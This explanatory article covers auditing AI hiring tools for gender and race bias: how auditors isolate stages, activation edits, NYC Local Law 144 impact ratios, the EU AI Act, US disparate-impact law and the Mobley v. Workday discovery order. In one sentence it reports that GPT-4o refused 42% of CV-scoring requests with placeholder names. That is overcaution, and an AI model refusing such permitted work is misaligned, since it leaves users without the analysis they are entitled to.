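An auditor can separate the two steps by generating one summary under a man's name and another under a woman's, then submitting each to the ranker under both names. If the summary generated under the woman's name scores three points lower whichever name it is submitted under, the gap comes from the summary. If the score depends only on the name submitted with the summary, the gap comes from the ranker.

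Removing the name is an even simpler change. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of Japanese applications, women scored 0.139 points higher than men when the name was present, and removing it reduced that advantage by 0.135 points. Without names, the male and female versions were identical, so any remaining gap could only be random variation. This confirms that the name caused the gap in these CVs, but real CVs contain other signs of gender. GPT-4o also refused 42% of requests in which a placeholder replaced the name.

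The results of changing the prompt need the most careful interpretation. If the gap disappears under a new prompt, the old prompt helped to produce it, but the model may have learned the underlying association in pretraining or post-training, and another prompt could bring the gap back.

Replacing the whole system reveals little about what caused the bias. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared general-purpose models with its authors' own hiring model on real CVs. According to Webster's summary, the hiring model was more accurate and more equitable. The data, features, target and loss all differed, so the comparison cannot show which of them accounts for the improvement.

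### Editing the model's internal activations

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes while processing an input. Karvonen and Marks looked for directions in these numbers that correlate with race and gender, then replaced each activation's component along those directions with a fixed value. For an activation *h*, a direction *v* of length 1 and a neutral value *k*, an edit of this kind is:

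h′ = h + (k − v · h)v

The edit gives every applicant's activation the same value along *v* and leaves the components orthogonal to *v* unchanged. Karvonen and Marks report that this reduced bias in every scenario they tested, including the realistic ones where instructions had failed.

This is stronger evidence than a probe, because the researchers changed the information and the decisions changed too. It shows that the edited directions contributed to the gap in that model, but not whether pretraining or post-training created them. A direction found by comparing names may also encode social class or age. An auditor could repeat the edit on the base and post-trained versions to see whether the same directions affect both. That requires access to the model's internal workings, which employers using a commercial model through the developer's service normally lack.

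## What legally required audits examine and which stages they miss

An auditor's access limits which tests they can run. New York City requires a bias audit that needs little more than outcomes and group labels, so it can measure a gap between groups without identifying the stage that caused it. The EU AI Act also covers training data and labels, but leaves most of the checking to the developer. American discrimination law doesn't require an audit, though a lawsuit can reveal some evidence.

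### Levels of access

In this table, each row adds to the access in the rows above it.

| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do | Stages this can test |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Submit paired applications and compare their scores | None separately |
| Logged decisions with group data | Calculate impact ratios at the employer's real cut-off | None separately |
| Stored features | Run probes and, with the original recordings, check measurements | Features |
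| Training data and labels | Compare past records with current applicants, and the gap in the labels with the gap in the scores | Data collection and part of the target |
| Permission to retrain | Change one stage and keep the others fixed | All four, including the loss |

Even with permission to retrain the model, an auditor needs an independent measure of job performance to establish that the training target is sound. The evidence is also often split between two parties. The vendor holds the model and its features, while the employer holds the applicants' records and later outcomes, so an auditor working for one may lack access to the other's data.

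### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor compares selection rates. For a tool that scores them, the auditor uses a scoring rate instead:

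scoring rate = group members who score above the median of the whole sample / all group members scored

impact ratio = a group's scoring rate / the highest group's scoring rate

The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The ratios don't cover age or disability, and there is no pass mark. In the city's example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. The ratio for Asian women is 0.33, but it is based on 12 people. If one more of them scored above the median, it would rise to 0.44.

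The rule covers a model that scores an interview transcript, but not software that only transcribes the interview or converts a CV from a PDF. The auditor need not check whether the transcript is accurate, so an audit could meet every requirement and still miss a transcription tool that gets half of a deaf applicant's words wrong.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules let auditors decide how to access the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor may examine the features or the labels, but doesn't have to.

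### Passing at the median and failing at the cut-off

Few employers interview half of their applicants, so the median is usually far from the real cut-off. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women:

| Position in the ranking | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Next 80 | 34 | 46 |
| Bottom 100 | 50 | 50 |

Half of each group scores above the median, so the audit reports an impact ratio of 1.0. But an employer who interviews the top 20 selects 16% of the men and 4% of the women, a ratio of 0.25.

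This pattern can arise when a tool's features measure one group less reliably, so the median test is poor at detecting that fault.

The test can also make a tool look worse than it is in use. If two equally large groups have normally distributed scores with means half a standard deviation apart, the ratio is 0.67 when the cutoff is the median, but 0.91 when an employer rejects only the lowest tenth.

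An earlier draft of the rule compared average scores instead. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue that neither version can reliably detect bias, because both miss differences elsewhere in the score distribution. They worked for Holistic AI, which conducts these audits. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) recommend measuring gaps at every point in the distribution and explaining which thresholds employers use.

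Pooled data can also hide a gap. The rule lets an employer rely on an audit that combines several employers' records if that employer contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Suppose one employer selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and the others together select 360 of 900 men and 360 of 900 women. The pooled ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 0.95, although the first employer's ratio is 0.50.

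### What reviews of the audits found

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The 116 audits appeared in 44 reports and covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, but none of the low ratios came from comparing men and women as a whole.

That figure is hard to interpret because a full audit can contain 23 ratios, some for very small groups. A few would fall below 0.8 by chance even if the tool treated everyone alike. The rule also lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group under 2% of the data, and many did so for Native Hawaiian and American Indian applicants.

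The rule allows audits to use "test data" when there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports used it. One audit generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which could check the arithmetic but could not reveal anything about the tool.

The small number of published audits does not prove that employers are breaking the law, because the rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Consumer Reports' *New Research* notes that companies largely decide for themselves whether the rule covers their tools. Wright and colleagues (2024) coined the title of their paper, *Null Compliance*, for cases where an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

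The State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. The city has agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

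### The EU AI Act's duties for recruitment systems

The EU AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Article 10 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider (usually the developer) to examine its training, validation and test data for possible biases and take measures against them. The provider must consider where the data came from, how it was labelled and what it is supposed to measure. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on.

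These duties directly concern data collection and the target. A provider that trains on recruiters' ratings must state what it assumes those ratings represent. The technical documentation must also describe what the system is designed to optimise for, which relates to the loss. But the Act does not expressly require a provider to retrain with a different loss or to check its labels against an independent work test.

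Providers of recruitment systems normally assess their own compliance without an outside auditor. Regulators can demand the datasets and, under narrower conditions, the source code, but outside researchers have no such right. The effect of the duties will therefore depend on how often regulators use these powers.

Under the 2024 text, these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Employers can find the date that applies in the current consolidated text.

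### Disparate-impact law in the United States

Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a racial group or one sex, even if nobody intended it to. The case proceeds in three steps, which call for different evidence:

1. The applicants show that a particular practice causes the disparity. Logged decisions with group data may be enough to show the disparity itself.
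2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. This usually raises the question of whether the features and the target measure anything the job needs.
3. The applicants can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt it. The most direct way to find one is to retrain the model.

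To bring a claim, applicants normally have to identify the specific practice at fault. If they show that the parts of the process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. This might apply to a multimodal model that mixes all its inputs in one network, so applicants may not need to find the stage responsible.

Federal agencies have retreated from enforcing disparate-impact claims. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump signed an executive order in April 2025 directing the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil-rights enforcement. In 2026, the Commission also proposed rescinding its hiring guidelines. Neither step repeals the statute, so applicants can still sue. New York City's formula would also remain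 in effect, because the city wrote it into its own rule.

### What Mobley v. Workday has opened to inspection

Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and was rejected every time. He and the other plaintiffs claim that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability, among other grounds. Workday denies all liability, according to *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers.

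In May 2025 the court allowed Mobley to invite others to join the age claims. In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin rejected Workday's argument that federal age-discrimination law does not protect job applicants. In June she let claims under California law proceed, along with one plaintiff's claim that the tools screened her out because of asthma and past cancer. HR Dive reported both rulings. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. None of these rulings decides whether the tools discriminate.

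The plaintiffs also asked for evidence about how the tools perform. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, describe the resulting order of 29 May 2026:

| Evidence requested | Ruling | What it might have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Workday's bias-testing data | Protected by attorney-client privilege | Any gaps that Workday had already measured |
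| Applicant data held for Workday's customers | Workday does not control the data | Selection rates by group |
| Workday's own workforce reports to federal agencies | Workday must produce them | The make-up of Workday's own staff, whom it hires with the same tools |

The privilege applied because Workday's lawyers had selected the test data and used the results to give legal advice. *Behind the Privilege Shield* (Silva Blanco, Medeiros and Ross, 2026) explains that the privilege does not cover raw facts or reports submitted to regulators. Workday's standard contract gives customers ownership of their content (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The plaintiffs had also subpoenaed third parties, but some told the plaintiffs to ask Workday.

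The reports Workday must produce are a poor substitute. One of them, the EEO-1, counts employees by sex, race and type of job. It doesn't give their ages or the scores of the people Workday rejected, so no one can use it to calculate selection rates by age.

Judge Lin upheld the order on 24 June. The order doesn't bind other courts, but it gives vendors a reason to keep their most revealing tests with their lawyers. Houston Harbaugh advises companies to separate such tests from those they run for regulators, and warns that a company that cites favourable test results in its defence may have to hand over the data behind them.

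### Testing for bias without group data

An auditor cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. Of the audits Gerchick and colleagues collected, 83% lacked race or sex information for some applicants, and in several, applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest.

They calculated how much this could matter. If *x* applicants have no recorded group, the selection rate for a group must lie between these limits:

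selected / (applied + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + *x*) / (applied + *x*)

In the city's example, a CV-screening tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 White applicants, a ratio of 0.84, but 250 other applicants had no recorded sex or race. If all 250 were Black, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, depending on how many of them the tool selected. In the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. That share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

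Gerchick and colleagues also suggest using the unknown applicants' results to narrow the range. If the tool selected 120 of the 250, the worst case is that all 130 it rejected were Black and none of the 120 it selected were, and the best case is the reverse. With the White selection rate held fixed, the ratio then lies between 0.63 and 1.10.

An auditor could instead infer each person's group from a name or photo, but errors tend to shrink the measured gap between groups. Suppose two equally large groups have selection rates of 50% and 30%, a ratio of 0.60. If the inference is wrong for a random 30% of each group, the measured rates are 44% and 36%, and the ratio rises to 0.82, which satisfies the four-fifths rule.

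Collecting the information directly creates a different risk, because a leaked file of applicants' ethnicity or health could harm them, and an employer could misuse it. European data-protection law therefore restricts processing such data, although sex and age are not in the specially protected categories. The AI Act's 2024 text lets providers of high-risk systems process the protected categories where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also limit access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

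This exception covers providers but not the employers who buy their systems, so an employer that wants to test its own shortlists for ethnic bias would need another legal basis. Yet often only the employer knows which applicants it interviewed.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes giving only the audit access to protected attributes and having a person review any decision it flags. This prevents the scoring model from using those attributes directly, but the model can still use proxy features.

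### Whether auditors should get wider access

Outcomes alone rarely show which stage needs repair, which is the argument for giving auditors wider access. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that lawmakers consider having future laws let auditors inspect a system's design and test its parts separately. They cite interviews in which Local Law 144 auditors reported serious difficulty getting even the data they thought they needed.

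Vendors can object that their models are trade secrets and that training data contain the records of people who never agreed to an audit. Gerchick and colleagues point to a compromise in which the auditor runs tests through an interface on the vendor's computers, without seeing the model's weights. The vendor could also retrain the model there as the auditor instructs. This arrangement protects applicants' privacy less well than it protects the weights, because some tests of recordings still require a person to listen to them.

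Wider access can also make it easier to produce a misleading audit, because an auditor with many datasets and model versions to choose from can report whichever combination looks fairest. Choosing the tests, cut-offs and sample before seeing any results would limit this, as would publishing all the results.

Even without a change in the law, an employer buying a system can use the contract to settle who stores the features and group data, how long they keep them, and whether the vendor will retrain the model for an audit. If the employer waits until a dispute arises, the vendor may already have deleted the records or replaced the model.
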